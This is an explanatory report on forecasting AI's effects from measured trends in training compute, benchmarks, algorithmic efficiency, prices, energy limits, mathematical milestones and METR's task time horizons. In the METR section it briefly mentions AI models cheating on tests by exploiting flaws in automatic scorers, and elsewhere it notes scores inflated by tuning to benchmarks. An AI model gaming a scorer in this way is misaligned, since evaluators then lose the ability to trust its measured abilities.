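# Forecasting AI's effects from current trends, and whether society is ready for rapid progress

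## What does it mean to forecast AI's effects from current trends?

Forecasting AI's effects from current trends means starting from things people can measure today, such as the computing power behind AI models, their test scores, their prices and how many people use them, and working out what follows if the pattern holds. Governments, companies and researchers make such forecasts about work, science, security and public life. The main technique is trend extrapolation, which means assuming that a measured pattern of change will continue, or will change in some stated way. For example, someone who expects a price to halve next year because it has halved every year since 2020 is extrapolating a trend.

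Forecasts of this kind often seem to contradict each other. For example, a computer scientist might expect human-level AI by 2030, while an economist expects no large effect on jobs until 2045. Both can be right, because the first is predicting when a technology will arrive and the second when the labour market will change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American policy research organisation RAND, makes this point with a nearly identical pair of predictions. Language models drafted most of the review's text, which the researchers then checked and revised. It uses artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can.

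### From inputs to effects

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability exists once some system has it, most likely inside the company that built the system. Deployment follows when organisations build the capability into products and routines that many people use. Societal transformation begins only when the effects are large enough to show up in productivity, employment, national security or relations between states. Computer scientists mostly forecast capabilities, while economists mostly forecast transformation, so much of their disagreement is about different events.

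Forecasts can differ widely even within one survey. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all labour would be fully automated by 2116. Expectations of slow deployment don't explain the whole 69-year gap, since survey answers also depend on how a question is worded. Still, a reader who saw only one of these dates would get a very incomplete idea of what the researchers expect.

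The same difference is easy to miss in popular terms. *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, a 2022 essay from Our World in Data, distinguishes human-level AI, which is defined by what the machine can do, from transformative AI, which is defined by changing the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. According to the essay, transformative AI could arrive without anyone building a machine that resembles a human mind.

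Forecasting AI's effects requires inferring capability from inputs, use from capability, and effects from use, and each inference needs its own evidence.

Inputs are money, chips, electricity, data and researchers' ideas. Forecasters follow training compute most closely, which is the number of calculations used to train a model. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Inputs are fairly easy to count, and some policy frameworks even define AGI by a threshold of compute. Sarma and colleagues call this definition crude, because the same amount of compute can produce different abilities.

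Forecasters mostly use test results to link inputs to capability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. On MMLU, a benchmark with questions from 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86 percent in 2023. Forecasters usually want to know about frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given date. The leading model can change quickly. Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, four companies each released a model that briefly led the rankings. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) therefore defines frontier AI by what it can do, with no fixed threshold of size or compute. The main weakness of relying on test results is that a high score may come from test questions that leaked into the training data, or from tuning a model to the test, which makes the score poor evidence of how well the model does ordinary work.

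Evidence about how much AI is used comes from sales, usage records and surveys of firms. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), an economic model of rapid AI adoption, represents use and capability separately. In the model, capability grows exponentially, while the share of automatable tasks that firms actually automate follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. Automation lags behind what is technically possible because firms have to fit a system into their work, check its output and settle who is liable for its mistakes.

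Finally, forecasting effects requires statistics on output, wages and jobs, and a way to separate AI's effect on them from other influences, such as an ageing population, immigration and trade. Because uncertainty accumulates, a forecaster who is 80 percent sure of each of four steps should be only about 41 percent sure of the whole forecast (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), if the possible errors are unrelated. This calculation is only a rough guide because errors are seldom unrelated. For example, a more capable system may also be easier to adopt.

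Forecasters can separate the effects of AI progress from its likelihood by making conditional forecasts, which state what will happen if a given scenario comes true. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists for both conditional and unconditional forecasts. Without assuming a particular scenario, the median economist expected the US economy to grow 2.5 percent a year in the late 2040s. If AI surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median forecast was 3.5 percent.

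This design also let Karger and colleagues separate the sources of variance in economists' forecasts of growth for 2030. Disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy accounted for 16.1 percent of the total variance, and disagreement about which level of AI would arrive accounted for 0.3 percent. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in 2025: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

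The two findings can be reconciled. The economists disagreed about how fast AI would progress, and the middle half of them gave slow progress a probability between 17 and 60 percent. But they expected even rapid progress to add only about a percentage point to growth, so this disagreement had little effect on their growth forecasts. If someone thinks rapid progress would bring growth of 20 percent a year, their forecast depends heavily on how likely they think rapid progress is. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may miss people with the most extreme expectations, and that two respondents could picture different machines when asked about "rapid" progress.

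### Growth, doubling times and errors

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. For example, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI computes by combining many benchmarks into a single score, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem in steps before they answer) came out. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period. Training compute, for example, increases fivefold each year. The time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double is its doubling time, which is 5.2 months for training compute and 28 years for an economy that grows 2.5 percent a year.

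So one of the main inputs grows exponentially while a leading measure of capability rises linearly. Whether that is slow or fast progress depends on how much a one-point gain on the index matters in practice. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, leaves the question open. If each further step in ability requires a multiple of the compute needed for the last, exponential inputs produce only linear progress. If ability rises in proportion to compute, it grows exponentially too. Anything between the two is also possible.

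Exponential growth is unforgiving of small errors. With a doubling time of *d* months, a quantity grows over *t* months by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). Here is the effect of getting the doubling time of training compute wrong by a single month in either direction:

| Doubling time | Growth after one year | Growth after five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.2 months | 7.2 times | about 20,000 times |
| 5.2 months | 5 times | about 3,000 times |
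| 6.2 months | 3.8 times | about 820 times |

A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of 5.2 months when the true figure is 6.2 will be too high by a factor of 1.3 after one year, which is easy to miss in noisy data, and by a factor of 3.6 after five years. The same mistake has a much smaller effect on a forecast date. The 3,000-fold increase expected in five years still comes, but it takes nearly six. If the trend continues, errors in the growth rate therefore affect forecasts of when something will happen less than forecasts of how much there will be by a fixed year.

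Errors also multiply when a forecast combines several trends. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. They multiply the yearly growth in computing power per dollar (1.5 times), spending on hardware (2.5 times) and the efficiency of algorithms (3 times), get 11.25, and round it down to 10. But they also cite an estimate of 6 for algorithms, which would double the yearly rate and make a 32-fold difference over five years. They warn that with margins this wide, the middle forecast may be of little use to decision-makers.

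These calculations assume that the trend will continue, but trends in AI do change. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Knowing what drives a trend helps in estimating when it will change. About a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 came from longer training runs. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, a limit that developers would reach around 2027 (with a 90 percent range of 2025 to 2029). Developers could compensate by using more chips, but the leading companies have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole. Once they hold a much larger share of the total, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on how fast the industry can make chips. Capital spending on AI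 is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

A trend can also last because people believe in it. Moore's law began as an observation about the progress of computer chips. The semiconductor industry then built its plans around it, so any firm that fell behind expected to lose. Sarma and colleagues think AI forecasts can work the same way, attracting money and talent that help make them true. In that case the forecast partly describes what investors intend to do, and it may fail if they change their minds.

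### The main ways of forecasting

Extending a trend is one of four common forecasting methods. Groups such as Epoch AI and METR, which tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, fit a line to past data and extend it into the future. This method has the advantage of using observed data, but it cannot show whether a breakthrough or plateau is coming.

Modelling causes means writing down what drives progress or adoption and calculating the result. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would have enough computing power to match the human brain, and got a median date for AGI of around 2050. Later analysts put newer trend data into models of this type and got about 2030. An advantage of these models is that readers can see and dispute their assumptions. But some of the assumptions, such as how much computing a brain does, are uncertain by orders of magnitude, and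 modest changes to them can shift the forecast by decades.

Forecasters can ask experts for their judgements, either in surveys or through platforms and markets that reward accurate predictions. These judgements add information that no data series contains, but nobody has a record of success at predicting an event that has never happened. Forecasters can also write scenarios, which are detailed and plausible stories of how events could unfold. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes a world in which AI takes over AI research. Planners can use a scenario to consider what they would do in that situation, even if it has no probability attached.

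Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI in the past five years, and they treat this agreement as stronger evidence than any single forecast. That seems right only up to a point, because the methods aren't independent. Experts read the trend charts, and causal models take their growth rates from the same data. The forecasters also share social networks, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, and can make the same mistakes. A change in the underlying trends would throw off several of the methods at once.

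### Why readiness is a separate question

None of these methods can establish whether society is ready, which loosely means whether its institutions can use a technology and cope with its harms. Speed is a property of the technology, but readiness depends on how long institutions need to act and on which stage of the process brings the harm.

Different policies need to respond to different stages. A model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if its developer never sells it, so Sarma and colleagues want security measures to be based on demonstrated capability. Help for workers can respond to observed job losses and wage changes, which usually come later, but unemployment insurance funds, retraining places and benefits that move with the worker take years of legislation and administration to set up. In the adoption model of *Abundant Intelligence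 and Deficient Demand*, slow adoption gives institutions time to absorb the displacement of workers. A government that doesn't use that time can still be unprepared, and fast change may do little damage where defences are already in place.

People can also agree about speed but disagree about what to do. Karger and colleagues found that the public's forecasts of growth and employment differed only modestly from the economists', but 57 percent of the public respondents supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14 percent of the economists.

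Some decisions cannot wait for better forecasts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "evidence dilemma" for situations where policymakers must decide about a new technology before there is strong evidence of its benefits or risks. Acting early may create ineffective rules, while waiting may let serious harm occur without safeguards. For example, a government that wants better unemployment insurance in place when job losses come has to start building it before those losses have shown that it was needed.

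## How fast has AI progressed since the 2000s?

Forecasting AI from past trends requires a record of what systems could do at each date and what inputs went into them. Milestones in ability are easier to picture than inputs, but they are hard to plot on one chart, so most long trend lines in AI track the inputs.

### From desert races to chatbots

In March 2004, fifteen driverless vehicles set off across the Mojave Desert to compete for $1 million from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The course was 142 miles long, and the best vehicle got stuck after a little over seven. That year, in *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving through traffic as an example of a skill that would be very hard to reduce to rules for a computer. DARPA repeated the contest in October 2005 over 132 miles, and five vehicles finished. The winner, Stanford University's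 Stanley, took just under seven hours. Stanley combined hand-written rules with learning. Its lasers found flat ground close to the car, and its software learned the colour of that ground to recognise road further ahead in camera images. The desert had no traffic, so the race didn't prove Levy and Murnane wrong. The public could first hail a taxi with nobody at the wheel in 2020, in Phoenix.

Computer vision went through a similar change. In the 2000s most researchers wrote programs to pick out edges, corners and textures, and expected progress to come from better versions of these programs. Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton University, thought the field needed more examples, and in 2009 her group released ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that grew to about 14 million. A yearly contest with 1,000 categories of object followed. Each program had five guesses per picture, and its error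 rate was the share of pictures where all five were wrong.

In the ImageNet image-recognition contest, the winning error rate was 28 percent in 2010 and 26 percent in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training). AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Neural networks were decades old, and most vision researchers had lost interest in them. The Toronto team had far more training pictures than earlier researchers, and trained the network in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

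In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the leading Go player Lee Sedol by four games to one. The win came much sooner than expected. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need another hundred years to win at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed ten years. Go is a board game with so many possible moves that a program can't search very far ahead by brute force. AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest promising moves and to judge positions. DeepMind trained them on human games and then on games the program played against itself.

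Until about 2020, a company that wanted software to translate text or sort complaints usually had to train a model on labelled examples of that one task. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained only to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. A user could type in a few examples of a new task, and the model would often do it correctly with no further training. Because GPT-3 worked in much the same way as its predecessor, GPT-2, but was more than 100 times larger, many researchers became convinced that size alone could produce new abilities.

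ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 as a "research preview", was a smaller technical step. OpenAI took a descendant of GPT-3, trained it further on people's ratings of its answers, and made it free to use online. Public expectations changed far more than the technology did, so the attention a product gets is a poor measure of how fast AI is progressing.

### Reasoning models and the mathematics of 2026

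In the early 2020s, developers improved language models mostly by making training runs bigger. OpenAI introduced another method in September 2024 with its o1 models, the first reasoning models. During training, a reasoning model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training process reinforces the steps that led to correct answers. The finished model then tends to give a better answer when it uses more computing on a question, because it can take more steps.

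On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, scores rose from 49 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o in August 2024 to 87 percent for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, according to Epoch AI. The improvement was uneven at first. In September 2024, o1-mini scored 60 percent, but o1-preview, released the same day, scored only 50 percent. According to an analysis in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were as big an improvement on some benchmarks as the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all current language models. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model.

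Mathematics benefited most visibly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that Google's score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, rose from 28 points (a silver medal) in 2024 to 35 (a gold) in 2025. Olympiad problems have known solutions, but in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* (late 2025), the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI would work through thousands of unproven conjectures within the next few years and settle some well-known ones. That would have been much faster than the pace at the time. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), a website that tracks problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős had moved 111 of them from open to solved in the 20 months to August 2025, and some of those solutions were old ones that people had rediscovered.

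Tao's prediction came true in about a year. In May 2026 OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which had been open in geometry since 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that human researchers adapted the technique a week later to disprove another major conjecture. In September an unreleased OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.

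On 6 October OpenAI published the same model's solutions to at least 372 more problems, roughly 9 percent of the 4,000 or so the company had posed. Each solution took on average as much computing as about three hours of reasoning by a publicly available model, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). One new algorithm multiplies very large whole numbers in slightly fewer steps than mathematicians since the 1970s had believed possible. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi (2026) says he thinks very few people would have predicted it. Later that month OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The hypothesis was that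 the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. Computer scientists had used it to argue that many other problems are hard too.

The most famous result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was proposed in 1859. It states that all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs that make it equal zero), apart from a well-understood set, lie on one vertical line. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros from a region to the right of that line, but the region got thinner and thinner higher up the plane. One of OpenAI's October results excluded them from a strip of constant width. This still left the hypothesis itself open, and many experts had spent little time on it because they saw no clear path to a solution, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician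 Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes.

Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library ran several independent checking programs and certified the proof the next day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

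*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which the LessWrong user djbinder published in December 2026, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

It is less clear how much this implies about AI in general. OpenAI hasn't published which of the 4,000 problems its model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell how its success rate falls with difficulty. Mathematics also suits current training methods unusually well, because a computer can check a proof. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to its *Our latest work*. Mathematicians also disagree about how valuable the results are to their field. Twenty-eight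 winners of the Fields Medal, its highest honour, signed an open letter warning that using open problems to test models could close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. The unit distance result is one counterexample, because people quickly followed it up with further work.

### Why the milestones don't form one trend line

AI progress is hard to compare across tasks because miles driven, pictures misidentified, games won and theorems proved have no common unit. Test scores look more promising, but each test is useful for only a few years before it reaches saturation, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

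GPQA Diamond shows how a test's upper limit can hide the pace of progress. Claude 2 scored 35 percent in July 2023, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing on the test's four-choice questions. Two years later, the best score in Epoch AI's list was 87 percent. At that rate, about 26 points a year, scores would reach 100 percent in January 2026 and could rise no further. The curve would then flatten because of the test's limits, even if progress in the models themselves was speeding up or slowing down. ImageNet reached a similar limit. By 2017, 29 of the 38 teams in its contest had error rates below 5 percent, and the organisers ended it.

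A benchmark can also stop distinguishing between the best models well before any of them gets a perfect score. Stanford HAI describes tests in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning on which scores ranged from 60 to 90 percent, while as little as 3 points separated the top 15 models.

Test designers respond with harder questions. For instance, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a benchmark made up entirely of unsolved mathematical problems. Each new test starts a new series of scores, however, and someone has to decide how many points on the old test equal one point on the new one. Combined scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index do this by comparing models that were scored on several tests, but a model from 2026 and a vision program from 2010 have no tests in common. So no measure of general ability covers the whole period since 2005.

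### The growth of computing power

Training compute has a much longer record, because researchers can estimate it from published details of a system's size, data and hardware. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated it for systems going back to the 1950s and found that growth sped up sharply around 2010. Human Progress' *Training computation of notable AI has doubled every six months* puts the doubling time at about 21 months before deep learning took off and about six months afterwards. The first rate multiplies compute by about 50 in a decade, and the second by about a million. Until 2010, the growth came mostly from improvements in ordinary computer chips. Then results like AlexNet gave researchers a reason to buy many more chips and use them for longer.

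Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023, used 100 million times as much training compute as AlexNet had 11 years earlier, a doubling about every five months. Training compute for leading language models is now growing at nearly the same rate, fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while AI chips' performance per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. These two rates multiply to about 5.2-fold a year, so most of the growth in compute has come from higher spending.

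The supply of new chips is growing more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Companies have also concentrated more chips in single data centres, which helps explain how the largest training runs can grow faster than the total supply. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

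### Efficiency, and the argument about scale

Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Researchers measure this by tracking how much training compute models need to reach a fixed level of performance. The compute needed to match AlexNet's performance on ImageNet has fallen about threefold a year, according to research that Genewein and colleagues cite.

Estimates for language models are often close to that too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three: a halving of the compute needed every eight months (2.8-fold a year), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of fourfold a year, and an estimate of threefold a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first estimate concerns the compute needed for training, while the last comes from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect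 of cheaper hardware.

Other estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, according to Anson Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025 by following only the models that reach each level of ability with the least compute.

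A developer can catch up to an existing ability with very little compute by training a small model on a larger model's output, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. But someone has to train the larger model first, so fast catch-up doesn't mean that the most advanced models are improving at the same rate.

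Even a tenfold efficiency gain each year is hard to explain by new algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient. Their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Ho thinks much of the gain came from better training data, which the leading companies now spend billions of dollars on.

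An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold. They tested the main innovations of the period in small models and found a combined gain of less than tenfold. Other innovations in the literature multiplied that by less than ten.

The efficiency gains grew with the size of the training run. At 10^15 calculations, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design it replaced. At 3 × 10^16 calculations, it was 26 times as efficient. If the pattern continues up to 10^23 calculations, the overall gain exceeds 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from two innovations, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. On this account, developers became more efficient largely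 because they made their training runs bigger.

Ho finds this persuasive but not conclusive. The experiments stopped at 10^18 calculations, so the main result depends on extrapolating to 100,000 times as much compute. They also left out better data and the later stages of training. In the year before Ho's essay, models improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

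### Combining the two into effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute *C* this year and 5*C* next year, when better methods make each calculation three times as useful. The new model's effective compute is 5*C* × 3 = 15*C*, so the developer would have needed 15 times the original compute to get the same result with the old methods. After three years at these rates, effective compute is 15³, or about 3,400, times its starting level. It doubles about every three months, compared with every 5.2 months for training compute alone. If Ho's range for efficiency is right, effective compute could grow by a factor of anywhere from 10 to 250 per year.

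This calculation assumes that efficiency would improve at the same rate whatever happened to compute, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute. Between their two measurements, compute rose 30-fold and the efficiency gain rose about fourfold, so the gain grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.42. A fivefold increase in compute would then double efficiency (5^0.42 ≈ 2). The table compares this with a world where efficiency doubles every year regardless of compute.

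| Yearly growth in training compute | Growth in effective compute if efficiency doubles regardless | Growth in effective compute if efficiency depends only on scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 times | 10 times | about 10 times |
| 2.5 times | 5 times | about 3.7 times |
| none | 2 times | none |

The exponent comes from two small experiments, so it is only an illustration. The first row helps explain why the dispute has been hard to settle: the two theories predict the same thing as long as compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and their predictions differ only when that growth slows. If efficiency depends on scale, a shortage of chips or power would slow progress more than it first appears, and AI systems that automate research into better methods would still need more hardware to benefit fully from them.

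### The falling price of a given score

Cheaper chips, better methods and competition between suppliers all reduce what users pay. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year on average, but the rate varies widely. The price of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

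These figures describe abilities that already exist. The newest abilities can still be expensive. *The Price of Progress* links about half of the improvement on GPQA Diamond to higher spending on running the models, so a forecaster who looks only at record scores will overestimate how much AI has improved at a fixed price.

Existing AI abilities become widely affordable quickly, even under cautious assumptions. Genewein and colleagues assume that the computing cost of a fixed task falls only fourfold a year. A task that needs $1 billion of computing today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If the task is dangerous, governments would have about ten years before almost anyone could afford it.

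### What could slow the inputs

Electricity is the limit with the most detailed forecasts. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities causing about three quarters of the increase (*World Energy Outlook*, November 2026). Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and that the IEA doesn't expect them all to be built.

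Much of the difficulty is that power systems take longer to build than data centres. Epoch AI estimates that a company can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. A renewable power project takes one to five years, and transmission lines can take three to five times as long, according to TechRadar's *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids* (2026). Some developers want to generate power on site instead of using the grid, but a new gas turbine takes about five years to arrive. *The IEA Weighs in* reports that companies have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power but are building only 5.6.

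The IEA's projections for electricity use are hard to reconcile with the current growth in chips. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an earlier IEA report from 2026, projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year over those five years, it will multiply by almost 100. Each unit of electricity would then have to power more than 30 times as much computing, so hardware would need to double in energy efficiency every year. The energy used per AI task has fallen even faster, at least tenfold a year, but part of that drop comes from better software, which reduces the number of calculations per task rather than the energy each calculation takes. Unless hardware improves that quickly, either the IEA's projection is too low or the growth in computing capacity will slow before 2030.

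AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The IEA expects a shortage of this memory to last until at least the end of 2027. The memory now makes up 63 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The November outlook also forecasts continued bottlenecks in chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit.

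Developers could also run out of high-quality text to train on later this decade, according to an estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite. They can replace some of it with data that models generate themselves, such as attempts at problems or actions in a simulated environment. Training on a model's own output can make today's systems worse, but this is less likely when the output can be checked reliably, as it can in mathematics and programming. A shortage of human-written text could matter more for legal advice or management, where good answers are harder to verify.

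Spending on AI has grown fastest. Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI puts the upfront cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. The IEA is tracking 93 large AI sites with a combined capacity of 17 gigawatts, which should reach about 50 gigawatts when they are complete. At Epoch AI's estimate, the remaining 33 gigawatts would cost about $1.25 trillion.

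In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which leaves them increasingly dependent on lenders and investors. A case study of Anthropic that Epoch AI published in August concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The IEA is more cautious and expects the pace of construction to depend on market sentiment, including what investors expect to earn from AI. Forecasters can plan for shortages of turbines and memory because the delivery times are known, but investors can change their minds within months.

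## How is a trend in AI capability measured and extended?

Within a few years, AI models score near the maximum on most tests, so forecasters need a scale that outlasts any single test to extend a trend. They mostly use one of two scales. METR, a nonprofit research group, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, in hours of human work. Epoch AI combines scores from different tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR's measure is easier to interpret, but the ECI covers more kinds of ability.

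### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete with a given success rate, usually 50 percent. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), after finding that the time experts took strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

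No single benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2, from 2019, and hard enough for the best models of 2025. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and compared them by how long they take people, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The easiest set has 66 single steps of a software developer's work, each of which takes a person 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest problems take an expert a full working day. The current version has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has an automatic scorer and written instructions, such as to train a program that sorts items into categories.

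METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Typically about four people try each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a single slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one expert takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half.

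Next, each model attempts each task six times, with software that lets it run code and use other tools. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scorer. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100 percent success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

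log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the model's chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of success. A higher α means a more able model, and a higher β means that the chance of success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the odds are even and the left side of the equation is zero, so the 50% time horizon is the value of *t* for which log₂ *t* = α/β. For the 80% time horizon, METR finds the value of *t* at which the odds are 4 to 1.

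METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives its 80% time horizon as about 4 hours. If the 50% horizon is taken as 16 hours, these two points imply that the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, from 4 to 1 at 4 hours to 2 to 1 at 8 hours and 1 to 1 at 16 hours. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the model would reach 99% success only on tasks of under ten minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

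A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time. It isn't how long the model can work unattended, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The 50 percent is an average, and the chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again therefore helps with only some of its failures.

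### How fast the horizon has grown

METR plots each model's time horizon against its release date and fits an exponential trend. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't force the points onto a line.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

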